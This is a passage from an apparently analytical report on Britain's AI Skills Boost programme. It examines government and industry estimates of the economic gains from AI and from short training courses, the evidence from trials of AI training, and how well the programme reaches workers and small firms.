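On either correction, the top of the range falls by between £20 billion and just over £30 billion.

Another simplification, DSIT's constant growth factor, lowers the estimate because it leaves more of the increase in adoption until the final years. Filippucci and colleagues instead assumed an S-shaped curve, with adoption slow at first, then faster, then slow again once most firms have the technology. If adoption follows a simple S-curve that starts at 5%, passes 47% in 2034 and eventually levels off at 100%, about 22% of firms would use AI in 2030, instead of 19%. With the gain starting at zero, the result is £118 billion, almost exactly DSIT's medium figure. The same kind of curve gives £48 billion for the slow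 scenario and £161 billion for the rapid one.

The two simplifications nearly cancel out in the medium case, so the £140 billion is not clearly too high. But reasonable changes to the method move it by tens of billions of pounds, even with the OECD's assumptions unchanged. DSIT called the estimate "highly uncertain" and promised to update it.

DSIT also treated a percentage gain in labour productivity as an equal gain in total output, which is correct only if people do as much paid work as before. If firms use AI to cut jobs and the people who lose them don't find new ones, output will rise by less than productivity.

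### Does the growth forecast already include AI?

DSIT added the AI gain to the OBR's forecast but did not explain whether that forecast already included some growth from AI. If it did, part of the £140 billion would be counted twice.

Other forecasters do include gains from AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) builds them into its main economic forecast gradually, as evidence of them appears, according to the IMF staff paper *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026). As a purely hypothetical illustration, if the OBR had assumed that AI would add only 0.1 percentage points a year, the overlap would be about £17 billion by 2030.

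The £140 billion figure could be right as a measure of everything AI contributes to the economy in 2030, even if the OBR has already counted part of it in its official forecast. But a chancellor planning taxes and spending could not then add the full amount to that forecast.

The IMF paper also includes a comparison with a different model, in which Bellon and colleagues projected that AI would raise UK output by about 3.3% after five years and 8% after ten. On DSIT's baseline, 3.3% is about £93 billion, which is within the £55–140 billion range. Most of the projected gain comes from extra investment in things such as computing. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by only 0.5% after five years and 1.4% after ten. Bellon and colleagues warn that if firms buy much of the new technology from abroad, less of the extra output will be value added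 in the UK.

Their projection also assumes that the government fixes the UK's problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing firms. In the studies they reviewed, estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity ranged from less than 1% to 35% over a decade, a much wider range than DSIT's three scenarios cover.

### Why adoption starts at 5%

The 5% starting point looks oddly low compared with the rates of AI use in the UK government's January press release, which ranged from one in six of all businesses to 44.4% of large ones. Bellon and colleagues put the UK rate at 34% in mid-2025, close to the EU's 37% and the United States' 36%.

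| Share of firms | Which firms | What counts as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (2024) | All firms covered by the OECD's estimate | Regular use in core business functions |
| About 17% (mid-2025) | All businesses | Use of AI |
| 24.3% | Fewer than 10 employees | Any use reported in a survey |
| 34% (mid-2025) | 10 or more employees | Any use reported in a survey |
| 44.4% | 250 or more employees | Any use reported in a survey |

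The definition of AI use explains most of the difference. Filippucci and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of firms that use AI throughout the work it could speed up, so they left out occasional uses such as drafting an email. The imagined letting agency, where one administrator asks a chatbot for help with letters, could say in a survey that it uses AI but would not count towards the 5%.

The 5% is also an estimate. The UK had no statistics comparable with those of most other G7 countries, so the economists predicted its rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. DSIT then read the adoption rates off a chart in the paper. The date of an adoption figure also matters, because reported AI use in the UK almost doubled between 2023 and 2025.

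The last three rows of the table are consistent with each other. They come from the same Office for National Statistics survey, and the 34% for firms with ten or more staff falls between the rates for the smallest and largest firms. The one-in-six figure is still inconsistent with them.

DSIT was right not to use a survey figure for AI adoption, because the OECD's productivity gains depend on the OECD's definition of adoption. But the flaw in DSIT's formula is clear if a survey figure is used, since the formula gives a larger gain when less adoption remains. If 17% of firms had already adopted AI in 2024 and everything else in the medium scenario stayed the same, the gain in 2030 would be £192 billion instead of £117 billion. Subtracting the 2024 gain lowers this to about £88 billion, almost the same as the corrected figure with a 5% starting rate.

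The surveys are more useful for showing how firms use AI. Bellon and colleagues cite an international survey in which British businesses reported using AI more than average to process data and images, but less than average to produce text with language models. The foundation courses may help with the latter, since writing with chatbots is one of the main things they teach. But the OECD's model counts firms that use AI in their core work, and a firm does not become one because an employee learns to write better instructions for a chatbot.

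### The £7.5 billion estimate for the training

DSIT calculated its estimate for AI Skills Boost by assuming that 10 million workers would each produce 1% more. The average UK worker produced about £77,000 of GVA in 2024, so the gain would be about £7.7 billion a year, which DSIT gave as "over £7.5 billion". That is about 0.3% of the UK's GVA in 2024.

DSIT described the 1% as a cautious assumption and did not base it on a measurement of what the courses achieve.

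A one per cent gain is small, about 22 minutes in a 37-hour week. To achieve it, a worker who took a 20-minute course would have to save about that much time every week and use it to produce something. That is quite possible for an office worker who drafts letters all day and had never used a chatbot before the course, but much less likely for a bus driver or a software engineer who already works with AI.

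The estimate also depends on several conditions:

- All 10 million have to be different people. If the partners reach 10 million completions and everyone takes two courses, the gain is £3.9 billion.
- The 1% has to be an average across everyone trained. If one worker in four gains 1% and the rest gain nothing, the total is £1.9 billion.
- The workers must have average output. Those in low-paid jobs, whom the programme particularly wants to help, usually produce less than £77,000 a year.
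- They must not have learned the same things anyway, for instance through training their employer had already planned.
- The gain has to last, though AI tools change quickly.

£7.5 billion looks optimistic given most of these conditions, but the programme could be worth its public cost with far smaller gains. A 1% gain is worth £770 of extra output per worker a year, so about 5,200 workers with that gain would produce £4 million in a year, as much as the contract for the first website. Employers also lose working time, but a nine-hour course takes roughly half a per cent of a full-time working year, so a 1% gain would make up for it in about six months.

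The £7.5 billion should not be added to the £140 billion, because the extra output of workers trained to use AI is part of the economy-wide gain from AI. DSIT did not estimate how much the training would speed up AI adoption, an estimate needed to relate the two figures.

### The wage premium behind the assumption

DSIT supported the 1% assumption with a review that linked AI use to higher productivity and an IMF finding that AI skills are associated with wages about 7.5–8% higher within the same occupation in the UK. The assumption seems modest at only about an eighth of that wage premium, but the premium is based on job adverts and is weak evidence for the effect of short courses.

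*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the pay offered in online job adverts that asked for a new AI skill with the pay in adverts that did not, using adverts from 2020 to 2024. It compared adverts for the same detailed occupation in the same industry, county and year, and allowed for the number of skills each employer wanted. The researchers used an AI model to separate skills for building AI systems from skills for using tools such as ChatGPT. In the UK, adverts asking for either kind of skill offered about 7.5–8% more.

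The study is careful, but it does not show that learning to use AI raises a person's pay by 8%. Firms in the same industry and county can still differ in size or profits, and those that ask for AI skills may pay better anyway. The study measured advertised wages, not what employers paid or how much new employees produced. Online adverts also include too many professional and technical jobs to represent the whole workforce.

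The American results are another reason for caution. US job adverts that asked for skills in building AI offered over 8% more pay, but those that asked only for skills in using it, which is what the foundation courses teach, offered close to 2% more. If the UK premium for using AI falls towards the American level, the 1% figure will look less cautious than it does now.

The pay premium for AI users may well fall if the programme succeeds. Bellon and colleagues suggest that the UK's high premium is a sign of scarce skills, and an employer has little reason to pay extra for something 10 million people can do. A lower premium would not mean the training had failed, because firms could then adopt AI more cheaply. Bellon and colleagues model a high premium as a cost that holds back adoption, and estimate that halving it would raise UK output by a further 0.8 percentage points after five years.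 On DSIT's baseline that is about £24 billion, three times the £7.5 billion.

But that result would require the supply of workers with AI skills to grow by about 27% in five years, through immigration as well as university and vocational training. Bellon and colleagues found the worst shortages among specialists and managers, such as AI engineers, data scientists and the people who fit AI into a firm's work. They welcomed the government's short courses for the general public but wrote that the courses "may not be sufficient to build these capabilities at scale".

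Higher pay for people with AI skills also doesn't guarantee more jobs overall. Jaumotte and colleagues found no rise in total employment in the parts of the United States where employers asked for more AI skills.

### The rival claim of £400 billion

Two people quoted in the government's January press release gave a figure almost three times DSIT's. Maureen Costello of Google Cloud called AI training key to a productivity boost worth over £400 billion by 2030, and Sue Duke of LinkedIn also spoke of more than £400 billion. Three months earlier, the government had put £400 billion in the headline of its announcement about Skills England's report on AI skills. It credited the figure to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a national strategy published in January 2025.

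The figure almost certainly goes back to a report that Google commissioned from the research company Public First. *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) estimated that generative AI could create over £400 billion in value for the UK economy by 2030, which it equated to growth of 2.6% a year. By October 2025, the government had changed "over £400 billion" to "up to £400 billion".

Public First began with an American database of about 17,000 work tasks in some 800 occupations. It used a language model to estimate how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by their importance to each job, matched the American occupations to British ones and assumed that AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect. The report describes these steps but omits the numbers needed to repeat them, so outsiders can't check the £400 billion figure as they can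 DSIT's range.

Timing could explain most of the gap between the two claims. Public First expected a gain of £400 billion by 2030, which is about 14% of the economy on DSIT's baseline. The OECD's fastest scenario, "rapid", reaches a similar gain of 13.5%, but in 2034. Applying that whole gain to 2030 would give £382 billion.

The 2023 forecast was bold, and later versions added a condition. Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns* reported Google's view that the UK would gain only half of the £400 billion unless more people started using AI. Two-thirds of British workers in Google's research had never used generative AI at work. According to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*, the original estimate left out the effect on some jobs and businesses.

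Google sells AI and is a founding partner of AI Skills Boost, so it benefits from a high estimate. Public First says that Google gave it no extra data and doesn't endorse its estimates. DSIT's figure is better to quote because its source is independent of the companies that sell AI and its calculation is public.

Two other figures can cause confusion. When it launched the Action Plan in January 2025, the UK government cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, worth up to an average of £47 billion. This productivity gain is larger than the OECD's but the sum is smaller, probably because £47 billion is the amount added each year, not the total built up by 2030. The other figure is also £140 billion but is unrelated to DSIT's estimate. Public First's *Google’s Economic Impact in the UK* gives it as the value of the economic activity that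 Google's products helped to support in 2025.

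## Whether short AI courses change how people work

In its estimate for AI Skills Boost, DSIT assumes that each trained worker will produce 1% more. For that to happen, the worker has to finish a course, use AI more often or more skilfully afterwards, produce more as a result and keep doing so.

The letting agency's administrator could get stuck at any of these points. She might finish her course and keep typing letters from scratch because her manager has never said whether staff may use a chatbot. She might save 20 minutes a week but have nothing useful to do with them. Or she might work faster for a month and then slip back into her old routine. The government's figures would be the same in every case, because they count only finished courses. Several trials from 2026 tested what happens after training, but most of them involved students, and few followed anyone for more than a day.

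### Testing the tool and testing the course

The best-known experiments on AI at work tested access to tools, not training. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the usual design, in which researchers choose workers at random to use a generative AI tool and compare them with workers without one. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of this kind, in which half of the 7,137 workers received a tool that worked inside their email, document and meeting software. The OECD's productivity estimate, on which DSIT based its £140 billion figure, also uses experiments with tools.

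A course is a smaller change than a new tool, because most people can already use a chatbot for free. Suppose a chatbot lets an untrained clerk write 20% more letters a day and a trained clerk 25% more. The course has added only five percentage points. To measure the course's effect, researchers have to give two groups of workers the same tool and train only one group.

Results from tool trials can weaken the case for training. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained much more. If access alone helps them that much, a course has less to add. But when the participants did a second exercise without AI, differences in education still affected how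 well they did, so the assistant had narrowed the gap only in work done with it.

### Controlled trials of short training

The trial closest to this question used about ten minutes of training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an exam on spotting legal issues. One group had no AI, one had optional access to a large language model, and one had the same access plus the training. Among students with access, training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. It also raised their marks by 0.27 grade points, a little less than the step from a B to a B+ on a common university scale. If training made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time.

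The training probably did more than persuade students to try the tool. It raised the share of students using AI by 15 percentage points, though 59% still did not use it. If the additional users accounted for the whole improvement, each would have gained 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or almost two full letter grades, which is hard to believe. More likely, students who would have used the model anyway also used it better. However, each group had only about 55 students if the groups were equal in size, and the study measured exam results rather than performance at work.

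A trial with real employees produced a less clear result. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 staff of the clothing retailer Gap at a one-day training event. All had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The morning group learned about its features and how to write basic instructions, much as in an introductory course. The afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", giving it background and feedback over several rounds. Everyone then wrote a reply to concerns about AI at the company.

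An AI model marked the replies out of 20. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test was also too easy, since 68% of the replies got full marks. Full marks were more common in the afternoon group (77%, against 62% in the morning group), but the researchers chose that measure after seeing how many scores were at the maximum. Also, 55% of the afternoon group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the morning group, so the afternoon participants who did hand in work may have been the keenest.

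Both groups received training, so the trial compares two kinds of training and can't show whether either is better than none. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and is a founding partner of AI Skills Boost, though they reported these weaknesses themselves.

An earlier exercise on the same day suggests that training should not dictate how people work. Afternoon pairs had to meet online, talk through a plan and ask Copilot to draft it from a transcript of the conversation. They averaged 10.7 out of 22, while morning pairs, who could use Copilot however they liked, averaged 15.6. Many afternoon pairs could not connect to each other, and more than a quarter produced no document. The marking model's bias towards longer documents accounts for about a third of the gap in scores. Afternoon tiredness alone could not explain a gap this large.

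Shorter lessons have had mixed results with students. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) describes a test of a 45-minute lesson on instructing AI to write programs, involving 55 students. The group that took the lesson improved by 0.76 points more on a programming task than the comparison group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice that size.

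Students' confidence rose by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale in the comparison group, even though that group's task scores hardly changed, and it rose more in the experimental group. So a course can make people feel much more capable without making them noticeably better at the work. The government justified its programme partly by citing the low share of workers who feel confident using AI, but a rise in that share would not be enough to show that the courses had worked.

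Questionnaires on AI literacy have a similar limit. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers recruited 313 American adults to test an exercise in which people play the part of a language model as it learns. Those who did the exercise rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the comparison group. The difference is fairly large, at more than half a standard deviation, but the scale records people's own view of their knowledge, not how they work.

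### Time saved in UK workplaces

The main British evidence comes from Google's AI Works pilots, which followed people for longer than these trials did. Google funded the pilots, and Public First, the company behind Google's £400 billion estimate, carried out the research between August 2024 and March 2025. Computer Weekly reported that 1,700 people took part. They came from groups of state schools, Enterprise Nation's network of small businesses and the trade union Community.

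Google's *A people-first skills pilot, exploring AI adoption in the workplace* (2025) describes a pilot in which participants had two and a half to five hours of training designed for their kind of work. Researchers asked them about their use of AI before the training and three months after it.

| Group | Weekly use before | Weekly use after three months | Daily use before | Daily use after three months |
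|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36% | 75% | 18% | 45% |
| People over 55 | 23% | 62% | 13% | 35% |
| Women over 55 (small sample) | 17% | 56% | 9% | 29% |

Seventy per cent of participants had also found uses for AI that the training did not cover. Online sessions worked about as well as sessions in person, which is encouraging for AI Skills Boost. But AI Works tailored its training to each audience, whereas most foundation courses teach nurses, clerks and shop managers the same material.

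The headline results compare the same people before and after training, so they include any increase that would have happened without it. That increase may have been large. *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity* (Alessi, 2026) reported that the share of UK workers using AI at work had risen from 34% to 73% in a year. Women's weekly use in the pilots rose by the same 39 percentage points, but in three months and before most of the national increase, so the training probably did speed up adoption. We can't tell by how much without a similar group of untrained workers.

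Workers in the pilots estimated that AI was saving them 122 hours a year, or about 7% of a full-time working year. They would have had to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. Google's claim that the training returned £10 for every £1 spent is even further from a direct measurement, because it comes from economic modelling by Public First.

These figures make DSIT's assumption look possible. If a course turned 15 workers in every 100 into AI users, as in Chen and Bao's exam, and each saved 122 hours a year, the average saving would be 18 hours per trained worker, or about 1% of a working year. But this calculation generously combines the choices of law students in an exam with the estimates of people whom Google had just trained. It also assumes that people turn all the saved time into output.

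The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used employment records covering about 7,000 Danish workplaces to study the effects of chatbots. They found modest productivity gains and almost no change in pay or working hours, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. Humlum told Reworked that employers could get more from the tools by encouraging staff to use them and by teaching staff how to start and how to check the output.

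### How long the lessons last

People can keep using what they learn about AI without getting better results. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports on 431 programming students who learned to write prompts asking chatbots for help with learning. Over the next six weeks, students in all four groups said they used such prompts more than once a week on average. Confidence in writing them rose far more in three of the groups than in the fourth. But average marks in the final exam ranged only from 67% to 71%, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

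How quickly a course goes out of date also depends on what people remember from it. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 87 university educators online and then examined the chatbots the educators built. The educators readily copied the parts of instructions that the course had templates for, but rarely used strategies without one. They tested routine questions and seldom revised their chatbots afterwards. As a result, they had not tested for 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse the chatbots. The training did reach other people, since colleagues adopted 63 of the roughly 215 chatbots.

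Templates are among the parts of a prompting course that go out of date fastest. A phrase that drew a better answer from a 2024 chatbot may make no difference to a newer one, which can ask for missing details. Directions to a particular button go out of date when the interface is redesigned. Habits such as explaining what a task is for, withholding private data and checking the result should stay useful for longer. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) includes two such habits in its definition of competence with AI: writing precise requests and checking answers for accuracy and bias.

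Checking will probably matter more as AI agents take on longer jobs. The administrator can read a chatbot's letter before she sends it, but if she asks an agent to handle a week of repair requests, she has to decide in advance what it may spend and which messages need her approval. The benchmark does not yet cover these decisions.

The audience for a basic course is changing too. By Alessi's figures, the share of workers who did not use AI at work fell from 66% to 27% in a year, so there are far fewer complete beginners for an introductory course to help than there were in 2025. Each of the trials above tested its lesson only once, so they don't show whether the same lesson would still work two years later. Until someone repeats one, an annual review of the foundation courses would be sensible. Google added a prompting webinar after the pilots because participants wanted more help, according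 to its paper *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle*, but training on a popular subject can still date quickly.

### What employers add to a course

In its own research, Skills England gives employers much of the responsibility for making training work. Its programme, Skills for AI: What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK (SKAI), grew out of a British Academy fellowship and has produced a guide for employers, case studies, a briefing and a methodology report. Skills England's *Research evidence, analysis and methodology* presents the work as a move from diagnosing the skills problem to finding out what solves it.

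The ten examples in Skills England's *Supporting case studies* (2026) cannot prove what works. The report calls them "illustrative rather than representative", and the organisations reported their own results, which nobody audited. At Airbus, 2,000 mostly office-based employees tried an AI assistant, and the average user saved "up to 4 hours per week", which leaves the true average unclear. The saving came from the tool and the training together. In one department at the drug company Roche, about half the employees said they saved four hours a week or more. Vertis Media, a small marketing firm, credited AI with helping to raise its turnover by an estimated 20%.

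Four of the ten organisations, including LinkedIn Learning, sell or supply the training they describe. LinkedIn also praised structured learning in a statement for *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*, the government's announcement of the project.

The cases are more useful as descriptions of what organisations did. Airbus made staff complete training before they could use generative AI, added AI to its list of job skills and set up groups where employees showed each other their projects. Cast, a construction consultancy, built its training around one complicated type of building application. KPMG concluded that training should be part of how a firm runs, "not a course".

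The closest comparison to AI Skills Boost is the Good Things Foundation's AI Gateway, a free set of short modules in plain English for people with few digital skills. Its learners, however, have support from community organisations. The only evidence so far is early comments, not measurements, suggesting that learners felt more confident and that some began to use AI on their own.

Google's pilots support the same point about employers. Workers wanted to know that using AI was legitimate and not cheating, and Google recommended that managers give explicit permission. A free course can teach the letting agency's administrator how to draft a letter with AI, but only her employer can give her permission to send it.

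The government has also tried subsidising employers directly through the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, a pilot scheme that helped small firms pay for AI training. In April 2026 Narayan said the government was monitoring participation in the fund and other programmes, as well as their impact, and that most of these evaluations were still in progress. He gave no figure for the number of firms or workers who took part. The results could be especially useful for AI Skills Boost, because they might show whether small firms choose more suitable training when they pay part of the price. A simple survey of the firms that took part would not be enough to show this, because firms that apply for training grants are probably keener on AI than other firms.

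The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, wants much broader incentives. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), which summarises the institute's September report with the Rigby Foundation, says that UK firms' use of AI is growing quickly but remains shallow. In a YouGov survey for the report, 85% of respondents worked in organisations that made some use of AI, but only 18% described that use as extensive (Business Quarter, *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize*, 2026). That share was 25% in large organisations and 11% in small ones. About a quarter of small organisations did not use AI at all.

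In the report's main estimate, better skills and wider AI adoption could add up to £80 billion to the economy by 2035 by raising productivity about 2.3%. The two figures imply an economy of roughly £3.5 trillion. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* that the modelling was based on the Office for Budget Responsibility's central scenario. Business Quarter called the result an opportunity, not a forecast.

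The 2.3% figure is also low compared with the OECD scenarios that DSIT used, the slowest of which reaches 4% by 2034. But the £80 billion depends on training across the workforce, better management and more investment by employers, so it does not measure what short courses could achieve.

The Learning and Work Institute proposes a skills tax credit to encourage that investment. Its *Tax bills and investment in skills* (2026), a separate October report for the engineering skills body Enginuity, sets the credit at 20p for every £1 a business spends on eligible training. The report estimates that an initial £900 million of public money would lead employers to spend an extra £2.2 billion.

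By a rough calculation, just over half of the money would subsidise training that was going to happen anyway. At 20p in the pound, £900 million pays for credits on £4.5 billion of training. If £2.2 billion of that is new, the other £2.3 billion would have been spent without the credit. The institute acknowledges this risk and says that tax relief would need to come with practical support and better courses. The credit would do little for AI Skills Boost itself, because the foundation courses are already free. The main burden on a small firm is the time its staff spend away from their work, and a credit would help with that only if staff time counted as eligible spending.

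### How Singapore follows its learners

Singapore has a longer record of publicly funded training, and it follows learners more closely than the UK follows those on AI Skills Boost. But it does not measure whether short AI courses raise productivity. A member of parliament asked whether Singapore's Ministry of Education tracked how many learners found AI jobs within six months and how their pay changed within a year. The ministry's April reply, *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026), distinguished between long and short courses.

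The ministry tracks whether people find work after long career-change programmes. About 8,000 people completed such programmes in information and communications technology between June 2022 and March 2025, and 44% found a new role or job within six months. The ministry did not say how many would have done so without the training. It had not tracked their pay, because many other things affect wages.

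The government does not generally follow the careers of people on shorter courses, which it sees as a way to keep up with technology in an existing job. Instead, learners answer a survey that asks, among other things, whether the training made them more effective at work. The government publishes the ratings for every course on the website where people choose their training.

The UK could copy the ratings cheaply. A beginner on the AI Skills Hub could then see whether earlier learners had found a 20-minute course useful, and officials could remove courses that few people rated well. The ratings would still be opinions, and the programming students' confidence is a reason to treat such opinions carefully. Unlike the UK, Singapore's Ministry of Education sets no target for how many workers take AI training, so it has less reason to favour courses that people can finish quickly.

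FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* reports that, in a small test in South West England, digital and AI training almost doubled jobseekers' chances of finding work. The participants had workshops with a tutor, individual coaching and supported practice, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of a short course that someone takes alone.

### A trial of AI Skills Boost

The government could test the programme without keeping anyone away from the free courses. It would randomly choose which employers receive help to take part first, and compare them with employers who receive the same help a year later. A workable trial could run as follows:

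1. **Recruit employers, mostly SMEs, whose staff already have an AI tool.** Every group then has the same technology, and only the training and support differ.
2. **Divide the employers at random into three groups.** One gives staff paid time for a foundation course. Another adds several weeks of practice on the staff's own tasks, with a manager's support. The remaining employers wait a year. Choosing whole firms stops trained staff from passing tips to colleagues in the comparison group.
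3. **Measure every stage.** Badge records show who finished a course, and tool records, with staff consent, show who used AI afterwards. All groups do the same realistic work task after one week, three months and a year, and markers who don't know who had the training grade it for speed and errors. Firms also report output, such as the number of cases closed per hour.
4. **Count everyone.** The results include staff who never started the course, because leaving them out would make the training look better than it was.
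5. **Publish the plan first.** An independent team names its main measure before the trial begins and reports the result whatever it is.

The realistic work task is important because a 1% gain in output is very hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of output between workers is 20% after allowing for each person's earlier performance. Each group would then need about 6,300 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gain (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 1)²). That assumes everyone in the trained group takes the course and nobody in the waiting group does.

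In practice, offering a course might raise the share of people who take one by only 25 percentage points. The average gain across the whole group would then be 0.25%, and each group would need 16 times as many people, about 100,000. Assigning whole firms, rather than individuals, to each group would raise that number further. A trial that measured performance on a marked task would need far fewer people, about 390 in each group to detect an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation, before adjusting for take-up and assignment by firm.

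The government has promised to track delivery, monitor the economic returns and assess the Hub's value for money, but these promises do not include a published trial design with a comparison group. The replacement website would be a convenient place to start a trial, because its supplier will handle both registration and badges and could invite employers in random order.

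## Reaching workers who need help and protecting jobs

Every adult in the UK can take the free courses, but the people most likely to sign up already expect AI to be useful. Applied to a workforce of about 34 million, the 2024 Ipsos survey implies that 7.1 million workers feel confident using AI at work, 8.5 million feel unconfident and 16.7 million are in between. If all the confident workers and about one in six of the middle group took a course, AI Skills Boost would meet its target of 10 million without reaching anyone who felt unconfident.

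Real take-up will be less lopsided, but the target gives partners no reason to look for nervous beginners, because a beginner and an enthusiast each count as one course completion and enthusiasts are easier to find.

### Who is likely to miss out

A care worker who visits people in their homes may have no desk or work computer. To earn the badge, she would have to hear about the courses, find a free one among the paid listings, create an account and study on her phone in her own time. The letting agency's administrator can find and take a course at her desk on a quiet afternoon.

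Some people need help with basic digital skills first. In January 2026 Narayan told an MP about the £11.9 million Digital Inclusion Innovation Fund, which helped people get online and included 85 community projects in England. Many of the projects helped people build AI skills, including one by Age UK Westminster on AI literacy for older people. But the fund was due to end on 31 March, two months after the free AI courses opened to everyone. The UK government's Skills for Life campaign also lists thousands of free or subsidised digital courses, including basic ones, but beginners have to know to start there and move on to the AI courses later.

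AI use at work is uneven too. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reports that in July 2025, 36% of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, compared with 23% of those with 50 to 249 and 14% of those with five to nine. Fewer than a third of employees used AI even in firms that had adopted it. Use has grown quickly since then, but in Google's pilots, older workers, especially older women, started furthest behind.

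Time may matter as much as confidence. At the 2026 minimum wage of £12.71 an hour for adults over 20, a nine-hour course costs an employer about £114 in wages for each person, and a 20-minute course costs about £4. The programme does not pay for this time. Employees in Great Britain have a legal right to request time off for training only if their organisation has at least 250 staff, which excludes everyone who works for an SME. Even when employees have this right, the employer usually does not have to pay them for the time off.

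Two business owners in Coast FM's *UK rolls out free AI training, but will it save your job?* (2026), a Sky News report, had good experiences with the training. Zunera Diwan, who runs a financial consultancy, had been sceptical and used AI mostly as a search engine. After training she used it for invoices, contracts and policies, and she said it saved her four or five hours a week. Diwan could decide when to study and what to change afterwards, while most employees need a manager's agreement for both.

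One of the programme's stated aims is to direct support to the groups of workers that most need it. DSIT's January explainer did not name those groups or give results for any of them, and the June total had no breakdown. The government therefore can't show that care workers, older workers or people in low-paid jobs have had their share of the training.

### Training in Barnsley

The government's local schemes in Barnsley come much closer to what these workers need. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026) describes the four projects that share just over £800,000:

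- **Barnsley College** takes mobile training units to hospital and social care staff and the wider community, and offers short taster sessions.
- **Atheni** will help 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. They will use AI set up around their own company's documents to prepare quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.
- **Fossu** works with the local YMCA, the chamber of commerce and Postnatal Minds. It will train 100 residents, mainly women returning to work and young people, by having them use AI on problems that local businesses face.
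- **Optimise Cyber Solutions**, with a training partner, will help 20 small businesses move from knowing about AI to using it.

The college's project removes two of the care worker's obstacles, since the training comes to her workplace and she does not have to find it online. Atheni's project addresses a different problem, which is that a general course leaves a builder to work out how it applies to his job. When he practises on a real tender, he learns something he can use the next morning.

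This kind of help costs far more per person than an online course. The announcement has no learner numbers for the college or for staff at the 20 businesses, but if the four projects reached 1,000 people, they would cost about £800 per person. Training 2 million SME employees at that price would cost £1.6 billion, about 400 times what the government paid for the first website and the services that came with it.

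Two earlier Barnsley schemes are for people looking for work or a new career. The AI Career Launchpad, worth more than £400,000, offers paid placements and six months of training linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship (roughly the first year of a degree). Barnsley College is the partner, and other colleges will be able to use the curriculum for free. Getting Job Ready with AI takes referrals from Jobcentre Plus and teaches people to use AI to find vacancies, improve a CV and practise for interviews. But the Cabinet Office describes it as a course for people "already comfortable using technology in everyday life". Jobseekers who struggle with online forms, and who probably find it hardest to apply for jobs, would have to find help elsewhere.

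Ministers call Barnsley a possible model for the whole country. In June the UK government set aside £53 million for AI adoption and innovation, part of it to expand the Tech Town programme. It also promised £5 million to each AI Growth Zone, an area chosen for new data centres, to help local firms adopt AI and train local workers. None of the Barnsley announcements includes a plan to compare the people trained with similar people elsewhere, so other towns could copy the projects before anyone knows which of them worked.

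### TechLocal and the offer to small firms

TechLocal, the £27 million fund that Kendall announced alongside the free courses, runs two competitions. One is for education providers that develop AI degrees and traineeships, and the other aims to get more people into technology jobs near where they live. Even if the whole fund went on its maximum of 1,000 jobs, each would cost £27,000. That may be good value for a lasting job in a town that has few, but it would mean only one job for every 10,000 people in the training target. Much of the money will help graduates and employers who want technical staff, so the fund does little for a shop assistant whose manager has just introduced AI.

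The December 2026 package for small firms is much broader. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects it to reach "tens of thousands" of businesses. The table lists the offers with the clearest training content or the largest stated reach.

| Company | Offer | Stated reach |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Three years of free support with AI, delivered by Enterprise Nation | More than 157,000 small businesses in the UK and Ireland |
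| Intuit | A new digital training module called More with AI | 15,000 small businesses at first |
| Google | Career certificate courses, and four AI events for small businesses | 5,000 course licences |
| Mastercard | An online academy on cybersecurity | 1.4 million SMEs (an aim) |
| eBay | AI training with six months of free access to ChatGPT Enterprise | No figure |
| Lloyds | Fully funded AI and data apprenticeships, with shorter courses | No figure |

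Mastercard's figure is by far the largest, but its academy teaches firms to protect themselves online, which is not AI training. Visa and Intuit together aim to reach 172,000 businesses. If all of these businesses were in the UK and none were on both lists, they would have to train nearly 12 people each, on average, to reach the goal of 2 million, and many have fewer than ten employees. If each trained two people, the total would be 344,000, about a sixth of that goal.

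Several of the other offers are discounts on products, such as Xero's accounting software at 95% off for six months. A discount may get a business owner to try AI, and practice with a tool often teaches more than a lesson about it. But taking up a discount doesn't count as finishing a course, and the full price returns when the offer ends.

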